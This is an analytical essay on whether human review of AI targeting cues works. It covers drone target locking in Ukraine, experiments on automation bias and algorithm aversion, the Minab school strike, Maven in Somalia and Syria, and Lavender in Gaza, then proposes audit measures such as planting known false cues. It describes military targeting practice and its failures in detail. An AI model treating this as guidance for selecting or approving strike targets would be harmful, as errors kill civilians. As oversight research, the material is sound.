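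Shumlianskyi writes that in some Russian reports of Hornet attacks, the drone changed its target and attacked infantry, which he takes as a sign that soldiers may be on its list of priority targets. A tracking error or an operator's change of mind could look the same from the ground. There are also reports of misses when the automatic lock failed to account for small obstacles. None of these reports gives a rate for such errors.

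A force could limit the damage by programming the drone to abandon the attack when it loses the target. The Hornet's programmable self-destruct mode might make this possible, but each abandoned attack would use up a drone, and some would let a real target escape.

### Is early approval enough?

The strongest argument for locking on early is the comparison with older weapons. Commanders have long approved artillery strikes that nobody could stop after firing. A Hornet operator who sees the truck from 500 metres away and loses the link ten seconds before impact may have made a later and better informed decision than the artillery commander did. Without the lock, Ukraine would also need several times as many drones for each target.

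Forces have reasons besides jamming to approve strikes early. The Azov officer said jamming makes up about 10 per cent of Russia's efforts against drones, which also include nets, interceptors and men with shotguns. He also said that autonomous recognition and attack allow a unit to launch several drones at once. A force might therefore limit its operators' role even where the link works well enough for them to look for longer.

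Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, calls the human in the loop "a nonsensical argument". He believes operators are nearly always under pressure to defer to the speed and authority of AI, though he supports this with a hypothetical case, not measurements. His objection applies even when the operator sees the target and the link works perfectly. He accepts, however, that a country fighting for its existence will use whatever means it has.

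A person who approves an area instead of an object decides much less about what will be hit. Software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer lets a person mark an area, after which the drones decide among themselves when and how to attack, according to The Decoder. If the area is a single trench that the crew has watched all morning, the person still knows roughly what the drones will hit. But military trucks and civilian traffic share the roads where Hornets search for targets. A commander who authorised a search there before a two-hour flight could know what kinds of vehicle use the road, but not which ones would be on it when the drones arrived.

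## Do people catch the machine's mistakes in experiments?

An operator with a clear picture and enough time can still misjudge a cue. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or the absence of an alert, against other evidence. An operator shows it by approving a strike on a tractor that the software has labeled "howitzer", although the picture shows a tractor. The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, in which an operator rejects a correct cue because it came from software. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, who ran three experiments on visual detection with nearly 275 students, call these failures misuse and disuse.

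Automation bias can cause two kinds of error. Approving the tractor as a target is an error of commission. In an error of omission, the operator overlooks a real howitzer because the software didn't mark it. Most of the experiments below test only errors of commission.

### Searching with a cue

A box on the screen shows people where to look, which helps if it is in the right place. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) asked 56 people to search a virtual room of 48 objects for one they had just been shown. Some searched unaided, and others had headset cues that were occasionally wrong. As the title suggests, such cues can speed up a search but can also be hard to ignore when they are wrong. Each search had only one target, so the experiment doesn't show whether a cue pointing to a truck makes people miss an unmarked gun nearby.

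Automation tends to make people perform worse when its reliability is below about 70 per cent, according to earlier reviews cited in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* (Monfort, 2017). Monfort studied searches for battlefield vehicles and questioned whether this threshold, an average over many different tasks, applies to such searches. It is unrelated to Ukraine's 70 per cent figure for Avengers, which measures recall.

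People miss an item more often when it is rare, with or without software. This is called the low-prevalence effect. After many empty images, they tend to give up sooner on each one and to want stronger evidence before saying that something is there. An analyst watching hours of woodland footage with a single howitzer in it is therefore likely to miss it, which is a good reason to use a detector.

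The effect can also make people worse at reviewing a good detector, because its false cues are rare. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied.

A better detector can reduce the number of wrong targets a force approves, even if its reviewer catches a smaller share of the false cues. Suppose, using invented figures, that one detector produces 200 false cues and its reviewer catches 80 per cent of them, so 40 get through. A better detector produces 50, but its reviewer has grown used to correct cues and catches only 40 per cent, so 30 get through. The reviewer now prevents 20 mistakes instead of 160. If an enemy then introduces a new decoy and false cues return to 200, a reviewer still catching 40 per cent would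 let 120 through.

### Following a robot that guessed

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) reported the highest rates of deference in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In their simulated drone missions, participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each. Every picture carried a symbol meaning "enemy" or "civilian ally". One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried and how confident they were.

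A robot then agreed or disagreed with the participant's answer. The participant could change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and its advice was random. It disagreed in half of the 12 rounds, whether or not the participant was right.

| | 135 students, in person | 423 US adults, online |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
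| Changed answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answer correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decision to fire or withdraw went against first answer after disagreement | 61.9% | 66.7% |

Participants were less likely to change a correct answer than an incorrect one, and those who kept their answers had been more confident at the start. They were also less likely to change an answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy", so they resisted advice to attack more than advice to hold fire. Even so, the robot's disagreement lowered their accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

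A human-like appearance mattered little. In the online experiment, participants whose machine showed its advice only in a text box changed their answers in 65.1 per cent of disagreements, compared with 67.9 per cent for those advised by the humanoid robot. A plain label on a targeting screen could therefore be persuasive too.

It is less clear that the participants were being unreasonable. They had to remember a symbol that had vanished, so they could not check the robot's advice against the picture. Nobody told them whether their answers were right, so they could not discover that the robot was guessing. In the online experiment, they rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 on average and their own at 2.85. Changing their answers would have been sensible if the robot had been better at the task, but they were wrong to assume this without any evidence.

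A reviewer looking at a howitzer under a net usually has more information than Holbrook's participants did, because the picture is still on the screen. But a reviewer who receives only a grid reference and a label is in much the same position as they were, and armies often don't find out afterwards whether a target was real.

Participants also became about 16 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, when the robot agreed with them, even though its agreement was random and gave no information about whether they were right. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025), a study of drone teams in virtual reality, argues that a misleading AI can lead several operators to make the same error and feel confident about it. If that is right, a second reviewer who sees the same cue may add less protection than it seems.

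### Does knowing about AI help?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, based on the shape of its wings and tail.

After answering, most participants received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answers. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomized whether its advice was correct.

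People who scored lowest on a combined measure of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience changed their answers on the AI's advice about 20 per cent of the time. Those with moderate scores did so 25 per cent of the time, and those with the highest scores did so 16 per cent of the time. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge makes them more careful.

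The figures are weaker evidence of bias than that suggests, because they count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The participants also did little better than chance in practice rounds without time pressure, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of 5 when guessing would have produced 2.5. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a tested adviser. A more useful result is that, among people who did badly in practice, the share of good decisions about whether to accept the AI's correction rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

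### Are trained soldiers any better?

The obvious objection to these experiments is that they tested students and members of the public rather than trained crews, who know the equipment and have practised making decisions under pressure. Holbrook and colleagues concede that their task "bears no resemblance to real-world military threat-detection procedures".

Kahn and colleagues addressed part of this objection by repeating the aircraft experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check every feature against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the comparison group. These estimates adjust for differences in age,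 sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

The percentages look much lower than Holbrook's, partly because they include rounds in which the wrong advice matched a participant's own wrong answer, so the participant had no reason to change it. The cadets got 77 per cent of their practice rounds right and the public 52 per cent. If each group did as well in the easier rounds as in practice, the cadets gave up a correct answer about 11 per cent of the time when the AI contradicted it, and the public about 35 per cent. The cadets' result is encouraging because it suggests that people who can do the task and see the evidence usually stick to a correct judgement.

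It is harder to say why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching about AI may have helped, but they did not assign that training at random. The cadets were volunteers who took the survey three years after the public did and received a small amount of course credit. They may also have tried harder.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they treat as algorithm aversion. But their table seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right. Such a cadet had no reason to change the answer, yet would be counted as rejecting good advice. The cadets played five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in all, and about 44 per cent of rounds came with AI advice. That makes about 519 trials, almost exactly the 516 in the table. The experiment may show some algorithm aversion,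 but we cannot judge how much from the 45 per cent figure.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as "extensively tested" as when it was described as still in testing (8.5 against 4.6 per cent). In the experiment, the description had no connection with whether the advice was right, though in real life it would often be sensible to trust a tested system more. Officers who hear that a detector has passed its tests may therefore defer to it more, even in terrain where nobody has tested it.

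### What Israeli personnel did

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, is the largest recent experimental study with military participants. It used a replica of an AI decision-support system for military targeting. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who showed algorithm aversion instead of automation bias, especially when a strike was likely to cause high collateral damage.

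The Carnegie Endowment (2026) published what appears to be the researchers' own account of the work. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. More detailed information eliminated the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but they warn that this is a single study with clear limitations.

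This is the best available answer to the objection about students, and it casts serious doubt on the idea that military staff automatically approve whatever a machine proposes. But it measures willingness to approve, not the ability to spot errors. A reviewer who approves 60 per cent of the software's targets and 70 per cent of the human officers' is wary of software, but may still approve tractors as often as howitzers. To measure whether reviewers catch errors, the researchers would have to compare how often they approve correct recommendations and how often they approve wrong ones.

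The aversion was also strongest where many civilians might die. Reviewers may be less cautious about a suspected howitzer at the edge of an empty wood, where a strike seems unlikely to kill many civilians. Experiments also cannot easily reproduce a night shift on which the two hundredth cue arrives while the other side is shelling friendly troops.

Even experts do not always perform better with AI help. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) lists studies in which AI help improved people's accuracy and others in which it made no difference or reduced accuracy. In one of the listed studies, from 2023, AI predictions did not improve the performance of expert radiologists.

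### When there are too many cues

Even an unbiased reviewer needs time. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025), people used a decision tree to classify 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects as hostile or non-hostile in two minutes. The analysis covers 18 people who completed at least 55 per cent of their tasks.

Their results fitted a simple model in which each decision takes 12 seconds. A person can then make ten proper decisions in a round, and the system classifies any remaining objects effectively at random, with a 50 per cent chance of being right. If we assume the person gets 95 per cent of the ten right, overall accuracy with 15 objects drops to 80 per cent, even though the person works just as carefully.

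A force could avoid the coin tosses by treating every unreviewed cue as rejected, which would mean striking fewer wrong targets but also missing some real ones. The 12 seconds is only a rough guide because there were so few participants, and reviewing a camouflaged vehicle would probably take longer. A force can decide how to handle unreviewed cues before anyone starts reviewing, and that choice matters however long each decision takes.

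### What helps

A common recommendation is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), which summarises research on human oversight of AI, reports that this can reduce over-reliance because it makes people think about the problem first. However, Holbrook and colleagues mention that one of the main experiments behind the idea was about planning healthy meals. In their own experiments, participants recorded a judgement first and still reversed it in most cases where the machine disagreed. There was no comparison group that saw the machine's advice first, so we can't tell whether recording a judgement reduced the reversals.

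The method is also awkward for hidden vehicles, because a reviewer needs the software's cue to know where to look. A force could show the reviewer the location without the label and ask what is there. If the reviewer answered "tractor" and the software had labelled it "howitzer", the force could check again with another sensor. That would test the classification, but the reviewer would still know that the software had flagged the location.

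According to *Human-AI Complementarity*, showing people numerical confidence scores or explaining which features influenced the result does not reliably help them judge when to trust the software. Both can make over-reliance worse.

Explanations seem to help in some settings and harm in others. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* reports that they reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. In research on spotting disinformation, written explanations improved non-experts' accuracy but led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong. An explanation that a reviewer can check, such as a thermal image showing a warm engine in the right place, is probably safer than a fluent sentence saying the object resembles a howitzer.

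Another approach is to give people a separate part of the problem. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which human judgement was most needed. The AI got 46 right and 76 wrong. Showing people the AI's leading answers made them more accurate on the questions it got right, but not meaningfully more accurate on those it got wrong, where they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. This pattern did not appear when people instead answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers.

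For a suspected howitzer, one person might check whether any friendly unit is nearby while another looks for tracks or ammunition in earlier footage. Neither would need to know how the software had labelled the object, and their answers would add evidence that the software lacked. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* gives a theoretical reason why this should help, arguing that the benefit of AI assistance depends on the machine's accuracy and on how much its evidence overlaps with the person's.

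Reviewers can do well when they have good evidence and can inspect it. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked legal cases against a list of requirements with help from an AI assistant. They followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of its mistakes, and its correct advice helped them more than its wrong advice hurt them. The assistant was more accurate than unaided reviewers on every requirement, so they had much to gain from its advice. They also had case documents to check, and no enemy was trying to deceive them.

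Training people on the machine's errors is promising but less well tested for this kind of work. *Human-AI Complementarity* reports that people and AI are more likely to work well together if the people have learned where each is strong and weak. For vehicle detection, that would mean showing reviewers the tractors, wrecks and shadows that their version of the detector had mislabelled, and repeating the lesson each time the detector is retrained. Researchers could test this directly by training a randomly chosen half of a group of serving analysts, then comparing how many false cues and real vehicles each half rejected. Counting both would show whether the trained analysts had learned to recognise the errors or had only become more suspicious of every cue.

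## What do real strikes show about the quality of human review?

The best documented strikes in which AI may have helped choose the target were on buildings and people. No public audit of AI-cued strikes on camouflaged vehicles appears to exist, so outsiders cannot say how often reviewers stop an attack on a tractor or a decoy. The closest case is a vehicle that Maven detected in Syria in 2019, but it was driving through a village, not hidden under a net.

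Error rates from these strikes would not apply to vehicles, because analysts check a building against records that may be years old, whereas a drone crew usually has a picture of the howitzer from the same day. The lessons that do apply are about what evidence reviewers receive, how long they have, and how they respond to warnings. Nearly all the public cases are failures, since nobody dies and no journalist investigates when a reviewer rejects a wrong target. These strikes can therefore show how a review fails, but not how often.

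### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that the school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base. US military databases still listed the school's site as a Guards facility.

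That had once been correct, as satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Images from 2018 showed bright paint, a football field and markings for children's activities. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* takes this detail from Bloomberg's September 2026 reconstruction, which drew on more than two dozen current and former US officials.

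In 2019 an intelligence analyst noted some of the changes, but the note went into a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, where the old classification remained. In December 2025, two months before the strike, a satellite image showed dozens of people who seemed to be playing in the schoolyard, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, which relays a CNN investigation.

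The schedule left little time to find the mistake. According to The New Indian Express, which also relays Bloomberg's reporting, diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the operation, and staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets. CNN's sources said analysts had thousands of records to update. They started with mobile targets and the greatest threats to US forces, such as missile sites and aircraft, and had mostly finished those when the bombing began. Fixed sites came last, and many of their records were more than ten years old. A howitzer within range of American troops would probably have been among the first targets reviewed.

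Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, legal advisers and commanders all reviewed the school's site, and confidence in its label as a military site stayed high throughout. The only group responsible for looking for civilians never examined the site. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one.

Some staff also expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. If they took the lack of an alert to mean the record was sound, they showed the same kind of automation bias that makes people overlook a gun the detection system has not marked.

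The *New York Times* found that targeting officials had used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. Images of that age would date from around 2019, which does not quite fit, because the football field was already visible in commercial images from 2018. The officials' images may have been slightly older or less sharp, but nobody has published them.

### Bad data, a wrong inference or a missed warning?

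A strike on the wrong target can result from bad data, a wrong inference by the machine, or a reviewer's failure to notice a mistake they could have caught. In the howitzer example, bad data might be a map that omits a friendly battery that moved in last night. The machine would make a wrong inference if it labeled a clear, current picture of a tractor "howitzer". The reviewer would fail by approving the strike even though the picture plainly showed a tractor or the screen showed that the picture was three weeks old.

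There is little doubt that the Minab strike relied on bad data. According to Just Security, the core of the preliminary US finding is that outdated coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains target records, caused a targeting error. Such errors can happen without AI. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the CIA's director later told Congress that none of the databases used to check targets had the embassy's correct location.

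There is much less evidence of a wrong inference. Maven helped generate and prioritise targets in the campaign, and Bloomberg reported that it recommended the school's site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). But no published account reports that a vision model misclassified the school as a barracks. Software that ranks sites by their recorded classification will pass on a false classification even if it works as designed.

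The most disputed question is whether reviewers could have noticed that their information was wrong. The New Indian Express writes that human oversight is less effective when people receive incorrect information and "have no independent reason to challenge it". CNN's investigation suggests that commanders did have a reason. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) recounts that the targeting platform displayed alerts saying that records needed checking again. A senior officer had to sign off each flagged record before the site could join the target list. Three sources said that senior commanders approved strikes on flagged sites anyway, and one source said, "It was obviously old info." Two of the three said the commanders did this for speed, and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school.

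The two accounts can both be true. Officers may have known that a record was old and still felt sure that the site was a Guards base. If the alert appeared on a large part of the list, they also could not have used it to identify which records were wrong, only to see that the records needed another check. A recent satellite picture might have helped where another signature on the same record would not, because the fence, the separate entrance and the football field were all visible from above.

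For the howitzer, the equivalent would be a position report dated last week and marked as needing confirmation. A commander who approves the strike without sending a drone to look has reviewed only the report.

### What officials have said and what they have withheld

Death counts range from about 156 to 182. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, and a UN fact-finding mission counted 157. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed. In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reported at least 175.

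By then a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault, and the military had opened a formal investigation. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to CNN reporting carried by KEYT. An official said the delay since then was because the failures went back years and needed further examination. The findings were still unpublished on 23 October, so nearly everything known about the reviewers comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to shift blame to commanders, the software or another agency.

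In a non-binding report, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and in the town of Lamerd, where a strike killed 22 people. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had already argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, a duty under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I.

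Palantir, which makes Maven Smart System, told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting weaknesses in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Hindustan Times. Palantir may be right about its contractual responsibilities. People familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government is responsible for the data, but that users can come to expect more from a system than the contract requires.

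Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that AI helped staff process huge amounts of information while humans kept the final say over what to attack and when. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led the command, also believes that a human made the final decision on the school. No published evidence contradicts either of them. But a commander who clicks past an alert without studying a new photograph has also made the final decision, so human approval is not evidence that anyone verified the target.

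A source told Bloomberg that, after the strike, Palantir built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that might disqualify it. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Such tools could have connected the analyst's 2019 note to the target record. They could also strengthen staff's expectation that the software will flag any problem, which proved wrong in Minab.

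### One target every 86 seconds

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds. This is the rate of strikes, and it doesn't show how long people spent reviewing each target.

Many teams work at the same time and can start before the first day. The average time per target is the total working hours divided by the number of targets. The staffing figures in this table are invented because the real ones are not public.

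| Teams working at once | Hours each team works | Average time for each of 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 86 seconds |
| 20 | 24 | 29 minutes |
| 50 | 36, over three days | 1 hour 48 minutes |

Staff had also prepared some of the targets long before the attack. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that officials had been developing potential targets in Iran for several years and added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack. Someone may have spent days on the Minab compound. If they did so when it was still one compound, that work made the target look well researched without making it correct. Time spent on a target matters only if it came after staff last had a current picture of it.

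Having more analysts doesn't add time for a step that only one person can perform. If a single senior officer had to approve all 1,000 targets over three 12-hour days, that officer would have had about two minutes for each. The number of approving officers is unknown.

The pace fell after the first day. Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, according to a *Washington Post* report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That is a little over 400 a day after the opening assault. Software can suggest targets far faster. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency at the time said last year that Maven could make 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. If reviewers spent three minutes on each, 50 people would have to work without a break to keep up.

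### Maven's first years in Somalia

A single disaster cannot show whether AI makes strikes more or less accurate overall. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, tried to address that question by comparing US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm from air strikes, published the study with The Intercept in November 2026. The study's figures are given here as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for deaths per strike, which are calculated from them.

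| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The higher rate accounts for the other 19 deaths, but this is weak evidence. One in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, and with so few strikes, a change to one in five could easily arise by chance.

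Maven may have caused some of the extra strikes, since its purpose was to find more targets and speed up attacks. But the rules for strikes changed at nearly the same time. According to The Intercept (2020), President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, which removed a requirement of near certainty that strikes would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike.

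The looser rules applied during the last nine months of the "before" period, so Maven was not the only difference between the two periods the study compares. A month-by-month count would show whether strikes had already begun to rise in the spring of 2017.

Airwars' data may attribute some strikes to the wrong country, because several forces bomb targets in Somalia. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that broad inclusion criteria risk attributing other countries' strikes to the United States. Narrow criteria would miss covert American strikes. If other forces carried out more of the alleged American strikes in one period than in another, the comparison between the periods would be skewed.

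Shabibi acknowledges these other factors. He writes that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, which makes it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. His main finding is that no evidence supports its advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This finding is fair, but the same data could not have shown a moderate benefit even if there had been one.

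A Palantir spokesperson replied that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but gave no figures. The article includes no response from the Pentagon. None of the data shows what reviewers saw or how long they looked, so a rise in deaths could result from worse review or from equally careful review under looser rules.

### A correct detection near Barisha

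The case of the vehicle in Syria is a better guide to what could happen with a howitzer. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was aimed at the compound. According to Shabibi, who cites Manson's book on Maven, the software detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

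A man named Barakat later told NPR that he and two friends had been in the vehicle, on their way home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the result.

If Barakat's account is true, the detector correctly found a vehicle but could not identify who was inside, and the strike depended on that. A wrong inference by the machine is therefore a poor explanation for these deaths. The failure would lie in the human judgement that a vehicle 300 metres from a raid in progress was an enemy vehicle. Whether the commander could have noticed the mistake depends on what the crew could see and how long they watched, and neither is public.

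The case is also known only because Manson's book revealed Maven's part in it seven years later. In many other strikes, outsiders cannot tell whether software prompted the attack. An American strike in Iraq on 2 February 2024 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a student. At about that time Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said the command was "using computer vision to identify where there might be threats", according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. But when Airwars asked about this strike, a military spokesperson said that a comprehensive investigation had found no indication that AI was used at any point. Both statements may be accurate. Without the records, outsiders cannot tell which strikes began with a machine's cue, so they cannot yet compare the error rates of those strikes with the rates of others.

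### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

The most widely quoted figure for the length of a human review comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, software that reportedly rated how likely each person in Gaza was to be a militant. Its sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war, and that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike. One officer said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

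The officers said the reviewer mainly checked that the person was a man, because the militants they sought were men. They also said that a manual check of several hundred names had found Lavender wrong about 10 per cent of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 would have been there by mistake, and checking their sex could have caught only the women among them.

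At 20 seconds each, one person could get through the entire list in 206 hours. The reviewers lacked evidence as well as time. A drone operator with a clear picture can often tell a tractor from a howitzer in 20 seconds, because the picture shows the difference. Nobody can tell from a name and a voice whether a man belongs to an armed group, so a reviewer with ten minutes and no further evidence would not have done much better.

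The Israeli army denied the central claims, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack, and said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. This response confirms that the tool existed and that analysts used it, but the rule does not show how carefully they examined each target, or whether they did so at all.

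The dispute remains largely unsettled. In December 2024 the *New York Times*, which interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that Israel had greatly loosened its limits on civilian harm at the start of the war. The army acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed but said it had followed the law. The looser limits make hurried reviews more plausible but are not direct evidence of them. No independent audit of Lavender's error rate or of the time reviewers spent appears to be public.

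The officers' account is also hard to reconcile with the experiments on Israeli military personnel, who were more reluctant to approve a strike when the information came from software. Wartime pressure for more targets may explain the difference. The officers may also not have been typical, since they were a handful of people who chose to speak to a critical magazine. To find out which behaviour is more common in war, investigators would need the army's logs of when each name reached a reviewer, what the reviewer opened, and how many names the reviewer rejected.

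## How can a force tell whether its human review works?

Human review works if the reviewer has the information, time and authority to reject a cue, and does reject wrong ones. A force can check the information, time and authority from its own records, including logs of when a cue reached the reviewer and what the reviewer opened. Those logs cannot show whether the reviewer would notice a wrong cue, such as a tractor identified as a military vehicle. To find that out, the force needs some cues for which it already knows the right answer.

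### What to record

The most practical advice comes from civilian uses of AI. *Human review*, by the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, asks organisations to log every case in which a reviewer overrides an AI decision, with the reasons, and to give reviewers a manageable caseload. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that reviewers need to see the system's confidence and limits when they decide, and that overriding it must not hurt the careers of reviewers who are judged on output. For strikes on vehicles, this advice suggests six measures.

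| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per cue | Seconds from opening the cue to deciding | Someone may leave an image open without studying it |
| Share rejected | Rejections out of all cues reviewed | It depends on how often the detector is right |
| Accuracy of rejections | What the object turned out to be | Forces rarely investigate what they reject |
| Second source | Which other images or reports the reviewer opened | Both sources may rest on the same old record |
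| Age of the data | When the sensor took the picture | A new file date can hide an old picture |
| Authority to refuse | Who overruled a rejection, and how the reviewer fared afterwards | Reviewers who expect trouble may never reject anything |

A force should report review times separately for high and low scores, because an average can hide hasty approvals. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a recruiting manager who reads the applications that software has marked green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. A strike reviewer might likewise spend two minutes on a box that scores 0.55 and one second approving a box that scores 0.95. The average would be about a minute, although the high-scoring box had received almost no review.

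The second source should contain something the software did not use. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises the regulator's reasoning that reviewers without such information tend to rely on the system's output. A thermal image or a map of friendly guns would qualify if the detector worked from an ordinary camera image. The age of the data also matters because an old record can pass several reviews, as the one behind the Minab strike did.

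The design of the log can change what reviewers do. If they have to type a reason for each rejection but can approve with one click, tired reviewers will approve more. With a fairer log, reviewers would give a reason for both approvals and rejections, perhaps chosen from a short list.

### Why a low rejection rate proves nothing

Suppose two teams each review 100 cues and reject two. The northern team's detector is right 98 times, and the team rejects the two wrong cues. The southern team's detector is right 60 times, and the team rejects two of the 40 wrong cues and approves the other 38. Both teams reject 2 per cent of their cues, but the northern team catches every mistake and the southern team catches one in 20.

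A high rejection rate doesn't show that the review works either. If the southern team rejected 40 cues at random, about 24 of them would be real vehicles, and the team would still approve about 24 false cues.

A force has to find out what the objects were to tell good rejections from bad ones. Lawfare's *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making* (2022) proposed audits after strikes, mainly to deter staff from circumventing the targeting process. Such audits would cover only the cues that people approved. A force could also pick one in 20 rejected cues at random and send a drone back for a longer look, but that would be slow, and some vehicles would have left by then.

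### Planting false cues

A quicker and stronger test is to plant known false cues among known real ones in an exercise. Suppose reviewers approve 35 of 50 planted false cues. Their false-approval rate is 70 per cent, but 50 cues are only a sample, so the underlying rate could be somewhat higher or lower. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the plausible range:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

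Here p is the observed rate (0.70), n is the number of planted cues (50) and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. This gives a range of 56 to 81 per cent. Even at the low end, the reviewers would approve more than half of the false cues.

| False cues planted | Approved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 40–89% |
| 50 | 35 | 56–81% |
| 200 | 140 | 63–76% |

Fifty cues are enough to reveal a very poor review but not to measure a modest improvement. If the force retrained its reviewers and they then approved 28 of 50, the fall from 70 to 56 per cent could still be due to chance. The formula also assumes that the decisions are independent. If five people reviewed ten cues each and one of them approved everything, the uncertainty would be larger than the formula gives.

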